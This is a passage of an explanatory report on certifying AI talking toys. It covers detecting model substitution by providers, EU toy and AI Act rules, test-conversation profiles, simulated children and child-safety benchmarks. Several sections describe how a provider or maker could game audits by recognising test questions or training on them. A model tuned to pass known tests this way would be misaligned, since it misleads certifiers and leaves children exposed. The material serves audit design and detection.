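Cai and colleagues' false-identity experiment shows that a certifier could not rely on the bear's answer about which model it uses. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) offers a better, statistical method, which compares two sets of text, one from a reference copy of the model and one from the service under suspicion. A single reply proves nothing, since the same model gives varying answers, so the test checks whether the two sets vary in the same way.

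The tester puts the same questions to both, several times each, and counts how many positions in a pair of replies hold the same word fragment or character. The distance between the two sources is then

(average agreement within the reference pile) + (average agreement within the other pile) − 2 × (average agreement between the piles).

Suppose two replies from the reference agree in 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree in 12, and one reply from each agree in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets of replies came from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

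In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the method detected altered versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It detected every complete swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them as different from Meta's published models, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Some of the services differed from the published model as much as a completely different model would have.

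A laboratory with only the bear would have a harder time. Outside auditors usually see just a fixed user interface and can't control the prompts or the settings for word selection, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). If each exchange took 30 seconds, 250 replies would take a little over two hours, and the tester would have to clear the bear's memory before each one. The laboratory also needs a reference to compare the replies with. Outsiders have no copy of a model that the provider keeps to itself, but the method also works with replies saved earlier. The certifier could record a few hundred replies on the day the bear passed and compare later ones with them. That would check the whole configuration, which is what the certificate covers, although a difference wouldn't show which part had changed.

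Passing such a comparison does not prove that two models are the same, because different models can have a distance of zero. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method on companies that resell access to well-known models, warns against treating a pass as certification that the seller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the samples collected. A provider could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the certified model. Cai and colleagues found that the test caught quantized copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, a much weaker result than Gao and colleagues'.

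Occasional substitution is especially hard to detect. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, a cheaper model answered one request in ten. Once adjusted to tolerate differences between honest providers, the test had no power to detect this with 200 requests. The *API-TAIL* method caught the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of such cases and wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest services. But it needs a copy of the claimed model, so an outsider couldn't use it on most of the models that toy makers rent.

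A single comparison also can't show whether the model has changed a month later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Its method costs about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $146 for hourly model equality testing, but works only where the provider reveals the probabilities of the model's words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates a cheap alternative on 131 services that needs only the text. Both methods send requests directly to the model, so the toy maker would have to give the certifier access to the service it uses. Neither can determine whether a change is dangerous, so it would be sensible to repeat some of the safety tests when a change is detected.

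Stronger proof would have to come from the provider. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can produce a signed statement of what software is running there. A certifier could compare that statement with the record instead of inferring the model from the text it produces. The statement would not automatically cover the hidden instructions, and providers would first have to adopt the technology.

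### A model inside the bear

Most of these difficulties arise because the model runs on a server. If it were stored in the bear, the laboratory could copy the file and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Anyone could then buy a bear, recompute the hash and check whether its model was the certified one. Type examination would work much as it does for a bead, because every bear from the factory would contain the same file. A dispute between the toy maker and an AI company could not change what the bear said.

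The disadvantage is that a chip cheap enough for a toy can run only a small model, which is likely to misunderstand children more often. Faults would also last longer. If a bear with no internet connection explained how to light matches, it would keep doing so until someone recalled it. If the bear can download updates, the maker can replace the stored model too, and the certifier would again have to check whether the bear still matches the record, though it could at least check the file itself. The memories would still differ from child to child, so the laboratory would need its invented chef in either case.

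## What European law asks of a device that talks

Under EU law, the invented bear is a toy, a piece of radio equipment, a product with digital elements and, because of its language model, a product that contains artificial intelligence. A different law covers each category, and the maker must comply with all of them before selling the bear. The Toy Safety Regulation and the AI Act are the two of these laws that could apply to what the bear tells a child. The Toy Safety Regulation leaves the hazards of AI to the AI Act, which applies its main safety duties only to AI that it classifies as high-risk.

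### The toy rules

The Toy Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, will replace a 2009 directive when it starts to apply on 1 August 2030. It covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if they have other uses. A product's intended use depends on what a parent could reasonably assume from its functions, size and characteristics, so a maker can't avoid the law by listing a plush bear online with an age setting of 16. The regulation excludes computer games and other leisure software, so it covers a chatbot inside a bear, as part of the toy, but not the same chatbot on a phone.

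The regulation has two kinds of safety requirement. The particular requirements cover physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. They limit how loud a talking toy may be, to protect children's hearing, but not what it may say. Lawmakers deliberately omitted limits on speech, and Recital 14 leaves the hazards of AI in toys to the AI Act. Recitals are numbered passages at the start of an EU law that explain its articles and help courts interpret them, but they are not binding.

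The general requirement is much broader. A toy must not present a risk to anyone's health or safety when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". That wording doesn't exclude speech. If the bear tells a five-year-old girl that red berries are fine to eat, it arguably presents a risk to her health, because children that age tend to believe their toys. Even if the bear met every particular requirement, a national authority that agreed could order the maker to correct the problem and, if the maker did too little, take the bear off the market or recall it.

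Mental health appears only in recital 16, under which makers assessing the safety of a connected toy should consider "any risk posed to mental health" where appropriate. The general requirement refers to health without defining it, so, like Guide 51, it leaves open how much distress counts as harm. The safety assessment itself is compulsory. The maker must analyse the hazards before sale, update the analysis when relevant information appears and, for toys covered by the AI Act, take account of children's particular vulnerabilities.

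That assessment helps determine who checks the toy. Under Article 26, the maker uses module A, and so declares conformity alone, if it has applied harmonized standards that cover "all relevant safety requirements for the toy identified in the safety assessment". A harmonized standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A notified body must carry out a type examination if no such standards exist, if the maker has followed them only in part, or if the maker considers that the nature of the toy calls for an outside check.

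Whether the bear needs a notified body depends heavily on the word "relevant". Recital 69 describes the same rule but refers to standards covering all the *particular* safety requirements, none of which concerns conversation. On that reading, standards for the seams, stuffing and battery would be enough for the maker to declare conformity alone. Article 26 uses the wider word "relevant". If the maker's assessment lists dangerous answers as a hazard, the general requirement is relevant to them, and the bear needs a notified body unless a harmonized standard covers conversation. The second reading is legally stronger, because recitals, unlike articles, aren't binding. It also gives the maker a reason to leave conversation out of the assessment, although doing so would neglect its duty to analyse the hazards.

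### When the AI in a toy is high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk ones. Article 6(1) makes AI in a product high-risk if two conditions hold:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. That law requires the product to undergo third-party conformity assessment before sale.

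The toy rules are on the list, as the law firm William Fry notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, changed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as convenience or user assistance, doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger someone.

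The bear's language model exists to chat and tell stories, so it has no safety function and could count as a safety component only because of what happens when it fails. Suppose it tells the girl that the berries are yummy. The maker could argue that nothing malfunctioned, because the reply was one possible result of the model's normal random draw. An authority could answer that a toy for five-year-olds which recommends unknown berries has failed in any ordinary sense of the word. The authority seems to have the better argument, but the drafters of the definition probably had brakes and sensors in mind, where it is easier to tell a fault from normal operation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, another law firm's commentary, describes the change as narrowing the high-risk category to exclude AI that only assists users, provided that its failure creates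 no health or safety risk. The maker and the authority would dispute whether the bear meets that condition.

The bear's filter is a simpler case. If it uses AI to block dangerous replies, its purpose is to reduce a risk, so it looks like a safety component under the first part of the definition. Oddly, a maker that adds an AI filter plainly meets the first condition, while one that leaves it out can still argue about what "failure" means. The maker also has some control over how the filter is described, because the provider of an AI system determines its intended purpose. It might present the filter as a way to keep the conversation "on brand".

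Another argument is that the whole bear is both an AI system and a toy, so nobody needs to identify a safety component inside it. The article's wording allows this reading, but the corresponding recital in the Toy Safety Regulation refers only to toys with AI as a safety component.

The second condition holds if the bear needs a type examination under Article 26 of the toy rules because no standard covers its conversation. A third-party check required for another reason may not count. For example, connected toys that speak need a third-party cybersecurity assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act unless the maker has applied suitable standards or a certification scheme, but that act is not on the AI Act's list. Under the 2026 amendments, an assessment also does not count if the product needs it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

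### Whether a good standard would end high-risk status

Suppose European standards bodies write an excellent standard for conversation in toys and the Commission cites it under the toy rules. The bear's maker follows it, along with the standards for seams and batteries. Every relevant requirement now has a standard, so the maker can declare conformity without a notified body. But if the law no longer requires third-party assessment, the second condition of Article 6(1) appears not to be met. The new safety standard would then have taken the bear out of the high-risk category, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply to it.

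The literal wording supports this result. The condition is that the product "is required to undergo" third-party assessment, and a maker that has applied all the standards does not need such an assessment. The argument is stronger for toys than for some other products because Article 26 requires, rather than merely allows, the maker to use module A when the standards are complete, unless the maker thinks the toy needs an outside check. One could also defend the outcome as a reward for following standards.

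Recital 15 of the Toy Safety Regulation supports the opposite reading. It states that when a maker avoids third-party assessment by applying harmonized standards, the choice of procedure "should not affect the classification". On this reading, the second condition concerns the kind of product and the procedures its law provides for, regardless of which procedure a particular maker uses.

A recital cannot override an article, but Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as amended by Regulation 2026/1744, supports the same conclusion. It allows the maker of a product containing high-risk AI to declare conformity alone if the product law offers that route. The maker must also have applied harmonized standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This rule would never apply if self-declaration ended high-risk status, so the second reading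 is probably right and the bear would remain high-risk.

The difference matters most if the toy standards are complete before the AI Act's standards are:

| Is the AI a safety component? | Standards the maker has applied | If the choice of procedure doesn't matter | On the literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Complete for toys | Not high-risk, maker declares | Not high-risk, maker declares |
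| Yes | Incomplete for toys | High-risk, notified body | High-risk, notified body |
| Yes | Complete for toys, incomplete for the AI Act | High-risk, notified body | Not high-risk, maker declares |
| Yes | Complete for both | High-risk, maker declares | Not high-risk, maker declares |

In the third row, a toy maker would either need a notified body or be entirely exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, depending on how a court interpreted four words. In the fourth row, even a toy classified as high-risk might reach the shops without any outside body having listened to it.

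To make classification more predictable, the Commission published draft guidelines for feedback in May 2026, before the July amendments became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers AI in products and gives practical examples. A commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, concludes from this draft that only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component matters, even if product law defines the term differently, but July's regulation rewrote the Act's definition. The companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

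### What high-risk status would demand

If the bear is high-risk, its maker takes on the duties in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with changes marked in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Several of these duties are easy to apply to conversation. For example, the bear would have to log events automatically, and an inspector can check whether a log exists. The duties most directly related to safety are harder to check because the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

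Under Article 9 the maker must run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The maker must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Testing has to use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The draft rule about knives, with its limit of 1 breach in 40 conversations, fits that description well. But the maker chooses the threshold, so one company could settle on 1 in 40 and a competitor on 1 in 4. The only ground for objecting to the second under the Act would be that it wasn't "appropriate".

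Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. For a system that reads X-rays, accuracy might be the share of tumours it finds. Accuracy doesn't apply to a story that a bear invents about a dragon. The maker could measure the share of factual questions the bear answers correctly, but a bear that scored 99% on dinosaurs and planets could still tell children where to find the matches. A more useful figure would be the failure rate, the share of conversations that breach a stated safety rule. The article doesn't oblige the maker to choose that figure, but a declared number would at least give an authority something to test the bear against.

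The same article calls for robustness, meaning the system should be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. For the bear, this should include coping with a child's lisp, a television in the background, and mishearing "berries" as "cherries". The bear would also have to resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. How much resilience is possible depends on what the maker can afford, so a toy company and a hospital supplier might judge this very differently.

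Human oversight, in Article 14, is the requirement that fits a toy worst. The Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. This requirement seems to have been written for a trained operator at a screen. The person using the bear is five and may be alone in her room. Her father can't override a reply he hasn't heard, and by the time he reads the transcript that evening, he can no longer intervene. As substitutes, the maker could add an off switch, an alert to a parent's phone, or a rule that the bear stops talking after certain remarks. The Act doesn't specify how quickly a parent must be able to step in, or whether an automatic stop can stand in for a person.

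High-risk status would help the maker with its weak bargaining position towards the company that supplies the model. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Regulation 2026/1744 also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A small toy maker with a standard account might then get a contract that it would never have got otherwise. But a model supplier could also decide that toys aren't worth the trouble and enforce its terms against using the model for children.

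### The timetable and the missing standards

These high-risk duties do not apply to toys yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery, but not toys, to the part of Annex I where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Act will therefore apply in full to toys whose AI is high-risk.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
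| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in toys and other listed products |
| 1 August 2030 | Toy Safety Regulation |

For the two years between the last two dates, the AI Act will apply alongside the old toy directive. One of the Act's bans, which may already apply to talking toys, covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A toy that urged children to climb ever higher furniture might well fall under this ban, whether or not it was classed as high-risk, but one that occasionally gave a bad answer about berries probably would not.

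Products that reach the market before the August 2028 deadline will get easier treatment. If the maker lawfully sells even one bear in July, it can go on selling bears of the same type and model after the deadline without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design of the AI system doesn't change significantly. The bear's AI model may change every few months, so the exemption depends on which updates count as significant.

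The delay is partly due to late standards. According to the regulation's recitals, these and the slow appointment of national authorities made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organizations, for the standards in 2023. The request covers subjects such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which follow the Act's duties and apply to high-risk AI of every kind, from toys to medical devices. It does not list conversation as a separate subject, although a standard on accuracy or robustness could still cover it. The international project ISO/IEC 23282 comes closer because it concerns ways to evaluate the accuracy of systems that process language, but a method for measuring accuracy would not determine which replies are unsafe for a five-year-old.

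Regulation 2026/1744 makes it easier to develop a standard for talking toys, because it requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also adopt rules specifying where AI Act duties can be limited because a product law already gives equal protection. White & Case mention toys among the sectors where this could reduce duplication. The toy rules contain no specific requirement for conversation, however, so there is little duplication to remove in that area.

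Notified bodies will also have to adapt. The regulation introduces codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, including one for products under the toy rules and another for generative AI. A body that examined the bear would presumably need both codes.

### A speaker for adults

A smart speaker may run the same language model as the bear and answer the same five-year-old. If the maker designed it for adults and gave it no play value, it isn't a toy. As radio equipment, it has to meet electrical and radio requirements, but its conversation falls mainly under general product safety law and the AI Act's transparency rules.

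The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, allows companies to sell consumer products only if they are safe, and fills gaps left by more specific product laws. The maker must analyse the risks and keep technical documentation. It must also consider the people likely to use the product, including children, and any features that learn or evolve. The regulation is broad enough to cover a speaker that recommends mixing bleach with another cleaner. But it does not require a certificate or assessment by a notified body, and authorities usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

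The transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes in its summary of the amendments. A device that talks to people must be designed so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This also covers the bear, and what is obvious to an adult may not be obvious to a child who thinks her bear is alive. The duty doesn't affect what the device says next, so a speaker that disclosed it was an AI and then recommended the bleach mixture would still comply with it.

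An ordinary speaker is unlikely to have high-risk status. Radio equipment is on the AI Act's list, but any third-party check would normally concern radio performance, which no longer counts toward that status. So the girl who asks about berries would have more legal protection asking her bear than asking the speaker, even if both gave the same answer.

### Great Britain

Neither the AI Act nor the new EU toy rules apply in Great Britain. Its Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 are based on the older EU directive and have the same basic structure, with a general duty not to endanger children's health or safety and detailed requirements for physical, chemical and electrical hazards. A maker can declare conformity on its own if it has applied government-recognized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a type examination by an approved body, the British equivalent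 of a notified body.

The general duty is therefore almost the only rule that applies to the British bear's conversation. British law has no high-risk category and no obligation to declare accuracy or provide for human oversight. The government's July 2026 call for evidence and the toy tests by its Office for Product Safety and Standards could inform new requirements, but they don't create any. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers change product rules without a new act of Parliament, so Britain could in principle adopt a requirement for talking toys before the EU's high-risk duties begin in 2028.

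## How the test conversations would be chosen

The draft rule about knives allows a breach in at most 1 of 40 conversations in which a child asks about a listed object. The notified body or maker testing the invented bear has to decide which conversations to hold. A tester who always asks "Where are the knives?" may find a different failure rate from one who asks for help with setting the table, even though both apply the same rule to the same bear.

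### The operational profile

Like a chatbot, most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, recommended testing in proportion to use. Their method depends on an operational profile, which specifies a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. If testers draw their cases from this profile, the share of cases that fail estimates how often the program will fail for its users.

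For a talking device, the calculation is a weighted sum over types of conversation:

failure rate = sum of (share of conversations of each type) × (failure rate within that type).

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the idea to chatbots and illustrates it with an old study of nine large IBM programs. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in every 5,000 years of use, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same period. The number of bad answers a tester can provoke is therefore a poor guide to how many a family will hear.

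Zhao separates testing that looks for faults from testing that supports a decision to accept a product. PIRG's researchers were looking for faults, so they were right to ask toys about guns and matches repeatedly. A certifier also needs to know how often such conversations happen.

### A profile for the bear

A profile for the bear would cover more than topics. The shares below are invented, but a standard would need real ones:

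| Feature | Share of conversations | Why it could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 60% aged five or six, 25% younger, 15% older siblings and adults | Younger children speak less clearly and phrase questions differently |
| Length | 50% under 3 minutes, 40% from 3 to 15, 10% up to an hour | Filters can weaken in long conversations |
| Time of day | 30% in the hour before bed | A child alone in the dark may talk more about fears |
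| Language | 85% English, 10% Spanish, 5% a mixture | Models behave less safely in some languages |
| Background | 40% with a television or other voices | The bear may mishear, or answer the wrong person |
| History | 95% with a child who has used the bear before | Stored memories change the replies |

The best available evidence on topics comes from *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 76 American children aged seven to nine designed talking versions of their own toys at a summer school. The logs contain 1,541 messages in which the children questioned or tested the toy. About 33% of these were about who the toy was, 32% what it knew, 21% what it could do, 9% whether it remembered things, and 4% whether it liked the child.

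These children were older than the bear's users, and their lessons steered many of the questions towards a picture book about a caterpillar. The categories also don't separate safe topics from dangerous ones. A question about lighting matches would count as a knowledge question, as would one about the largest dinosaur, so the study doesn't report the share of questions about dangerous topics, which is the figure that matters most to a safety test.

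That share can determine whether the bear passes. Suppose a standard allows the bear to break any of its safety rules in at most 0.5% of conversations. The laboratory measures the bear's failure rate for four types of conversation, then weights the results by two profiles, one for children who mostly play with the bear while others are around and one for children who mostly talk to it alone at bedtime.

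| Type of conversation | Failure rate | Share, playroom | Share, bedtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and stories | 0.1% | 60% | 50% |
| Facts | 0.2% | 35% | 30% |
| Feelings and secrets | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| Dangerous things | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.39%** | **1.21%** |

The bear behaves identically under both profiles, but it passes under the playroom profile, with about one failure in 256 conversations, and fails under the bedtime profile, with about one in 83, so a maker that could choose the profile would prefer the playroom one.

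Musa and Ackerman expected the buyer and the supplier of a program to agree on the profile before an acceptance test. Parents don't negotiate with toy makers, so the standard would have to set the profile. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles when nobody can defend exact frequencies. The standard could then require the bear to pass under every profile in the range, a requirement it would fail here.

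The laboratory could hold 250 test conversations of each type and then weight the results by how often children have each type. If it matched the proportions in the playroom profile instead, only 10 of 1,000 conversations would concern dangerous things, too few to measure much. If better figures on children's use appeared later, the laboratory could recalculate the result without testing the bear again.

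The knife rule needs less of this, because its limit applies only to conversations in which a child asks about a listed object, so the result doesn't depend on how often children ask. It does depend on how they phrase the question. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted one Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A bear might refuse to answer "Where are the knives?" but still answer "I'm a chef, what do I chop with?", so the profile has to include the different ways children ask the same question.

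### Where the conversations could come from

A laboratory has five practical sources of test conversations:

| Source | What it captures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions | Known dangers, in the same words for every device | Little once written, but a script can't react to the replies |
| Recorded use | What children say at home, and how often | Parents' consent and strict privacy protection |
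| Adult testers | Follow-up questions, and the product as sold | Weeks of skilled work per device |
| Supervised sessions with children | Real voices, interruptions and play | Recruitment, ethical approval and an adult for every few children |
| Simulated children | Thousands of conversations that react to the replies | Little per conversation, plus checks against real children |

Recorded use is the obvious basis for a profile, but outsiders have very few records. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* that no large collection of conversations between children and AI exists. In *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymized usage data for this reason. A new toy has no records, and those from an older toy may mislead because children probably stop asking for things their toy never does.

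Some scripted questions are based much more closely on what children ask than others. For *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), Jiao and Afroogh took 200 prompts from collections that researchers had assembled to attack language models. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), Arif, Borah and Mihalcea instead took questions and situations involving children that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online, and rewrote them in a child's language. A child psychologist who reviewed the rewritten questions considered them representative of children's concerns. This is reasonable evidence that children ask such questions, but not of how often they ask them, because adults are more likely to post about a startling question than a dull one.

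Adult testers can follow up on a worrying reply in ways a script can't. But Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI assessments, concedes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". An adult imitating a five-year-old is presumably even less realistic, particularly in spoken conversation.

Sessions with children reveal behaviour that adults might not think to imitate. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), eight children aged 6 to 11 tried three Curio toys in two sessions. When the toys misunderstood them, the children persisted, testing and provoking the toys and becoming increasingly adversarial. The profile of ordinary use should therefore include some provocation, separate from any deliberate attack. But the children had adults beside them and were used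 to working with researchers, so they may have behaved differently at home. Ethics also limits what such sessions can cover, since no laboratory should ask a five-year-old to request matches or act out a disclosure of abuse.

### Simulated children

A simulated child is a language model instructed to talk like a child. It can hold any number of conversations on subjects that no real child should have to raise, so it is the most tempting source of test conversations for a certifier. The evidence that it resembles a real child is mixed.

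Arif and colleagues showed 100 of their simulated child's questions to three human annotators. The annotators rated 70% as clearly child-like, 26% as having minor problems and 4% as not child-like. Murali and colleagues compared their simulated children with transcripts of real ones. The simulated six-to-eight-year-olds averaged 4.2 on a standard measure of utterance length, against 4.1 for the real children. They claim only that their simulations are plausible, and they are right not to claim more, because a model can produce sentences as long as a child's without producing the kinds of questions a child would ask.

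A whole conversation is harder to imitate than a single sentence. Liu and Fourtassi (2024) found that models could approximate the words and utterances of conversations between children and their carers, but made the two speakers too closely aligned and showed less variety than people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated adults. On the same customer-service tasks, 31 simulated users were more uniform and cooperative than 451 people, and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong.

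That could matter a lot for the bear. Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes in which a toy failed to do what a child expected, and in about half of them the child repeated the request, argued or insisted. One child whose toy had refused a request answered, "listen yes you can." A test in which the simulated child accepted the first refusal would not show how the bear responds when a child keeps asking.

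Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only that model moved the tested system's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Two laboratories using different models to simulate children could therefore reach different verdicts on the same toy bear, so the standard would have to specify the simulator as exactly as it specifies the diameter of the small-parts cylinder.

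The laboratory could sensibly use recorded conversations and supervised sessions to set how often each topic comes up and how children phrase it, and use simulated children to generate large numbers of test conversations. It could check the simulator on harmless topics by comparing the bear's failure rates with simulated and real children. If the rates differed widely, the laboratory would have little reason to trust the simulator on dangerous topics such as knives.

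### What the existing benchmarks measure

Researchers have already built several test sets for child safety. Arif and colleagues' KIDBench has 500 standalone questions for ages 7 to 11, 50 in each of ten categories. The categories include sexual content, self-harm, physical safety, bullying, family relationships, privacy and, as a control, harmless requests for information. Another language model grades each reply from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

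Thirteen models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 when nothing indicated that a child was asking. When the instructions gave the child's age, every model scored above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98. A laboratory that tested the bear's model without the maker's hidden instructions could therefore badly misjudge the bear.

Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm, as in the case of the girl with the secret about her uncle. About a quarter of the replies told the child to go to a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation. An average score across ten categories could easily hide this problem.

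For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, KORA, a project that publishes child-safety tests, tested 11 finished apps through their ordinary interfaces. A simulated child, aged either 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, had four conversations with each app for each of 26 risks, including grooming, emotional attachment and loss of privacy. A judge model scored each of the 1,144 conversations 0, 1 or 2, and 47% failed.

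Like Common Sense Media's figure for toys, this one doesn't measure the share of children's conversations that go wrong, because every risk counted equally, however often children encounter it. By KORA's own account, it is also unclear how closely its simulated child matches real ones. Neither benchmark covers five-year-olds. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* comes closer, with 2,312 prompts in 23 languages and a companion app for ages four to eight.

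### Long conversations through the bear's own microphone

KIDBench also includes 100 simulated conversations of five exchanges each. The quality of the replies fell as the conversations went on, especially with the weaker models. In the worst case, the average drop from the first reply to the lowest later one was almost one point on the five-point scale. Quality fell mainly because of blanket refusals and a loss of emotional support, rather than more harmful content. But five exchanges may take only a minute or two, far less than the conversations in which Kumma's safeguards failed. The bear's test conversations should follow the lengths in its profile, and the laboratory should add more long ones.

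They should also be spoken. A tester who typed the question about the berries would never discover that the bear hears "berries" as "cherries".

Such mistakes are common with young children. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025), a review, cites a study of children aged three to five in which the best system had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) of 57.8%. A newer method reduced this to 15.0%, about the same as for adults, but the children and their teachers wore microphones. Recognising speech is harder for a toy bear across the room with the television on. Accuracy also depends on the language. In *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the best of the speech-recognition models tested had an error rate of 66% on Arabic-speaking children.

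Some devices send audio directly to a model that can process speech, without transcribing it first. *RedVox* (2026) compared such models across languages and found that text questions had the lowest odds of producing an unsafe or controversial reply. Asking in Spanish instead of English roughly doubled the odds. The choice of model mattered far more, with a thirtyfold difference between two of them.

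A model that hears the child could in principle tell her age from her voice and answer more carefully. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test this by asking the same question in a child's voice and in an adult's. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that safeguards that look strong in text often weaken when the right answer depends on who is speaking or where, and that this is usually not because the model failed to hear the clue.

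A laboratory could test the bear by playing children's voices through a loudspeaker at several distances, with and without background noise. Synthetic voices would spare real children from recording lines about abuse, though they are probably clearer than a real three-year-old's. Testing by speech is slow. A thousand ten-minute conversations would take 167 hours, or about a week, with one bear and 17 hours with ten bears tested at once.

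Mishearing also complicates the scoring. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) checks whether a model understood each question before judging the reply, so that a confused answer doesn't count as a safe one. That makes sense for comparing models, but a certifier should keep the misheard conversations, because children will have them too. It should report them separately, because a bear that understood nothing would otherwise get an excellent safety result.

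### Questions the maker has not seen

Regulators can publish the dimensions of the small-parts cylinder because knowing them doesn't help a maker cheat. The only way to pass is to make the part bigger or stop it coming off, and either change removes the hazard. But if regulators published the test questions, the maker could train the model on them or add a filter that recognizes them. The bear would then pass but still tell children where the matches are if they phrased the question differently.

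If the questions are secret, an honest maker can't find out in advance whether its bear will pass or check whether the questions were fair, and an outside laboratory can't repeat the test. The questions also might not stay secret. When the bear's model runs on a server, every question passes through the computers of the toy maker and the model provider, so the first test gives the questions to the companies with the most reason to want them.

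*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, compromises by giving developers a practice set of questions while keeping the official set confidential. A tenth of the practice set is public. Both sets are drawn at random from the same pool, and each has 1,000 questions for each of 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to self-harm. MLCommons also holds questions in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to see whether systems do worse on unfamiliar ones. The benchmark grades systems on five levels from poor to excellent, and none received the top grade in the first round of results.

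The random draw makes the comparison informative. Suppose the bear broke the rules in 1% of practice conversations and 6% of fresh ones. If there were enough fresh questions, they would be unlikely to be that much harder by chance. It would be more likely that the maker had trained the bear for the practice set.

For conversations, a certifier could go further and publish its whole method for generating them: the profile, the failure criteria, the instructions for the simulated child and many examples. It would then generate new conversations for each test. Before starting, it could publish a hash of the opening questions so it could later prove it hadn't changed them to suit the result. Afterwards it would give the maker the transcript of every failure and retire those questions. A maker that disputed the verdict could ask a second laboratory to test the bear with another newly generated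 set of conversations.

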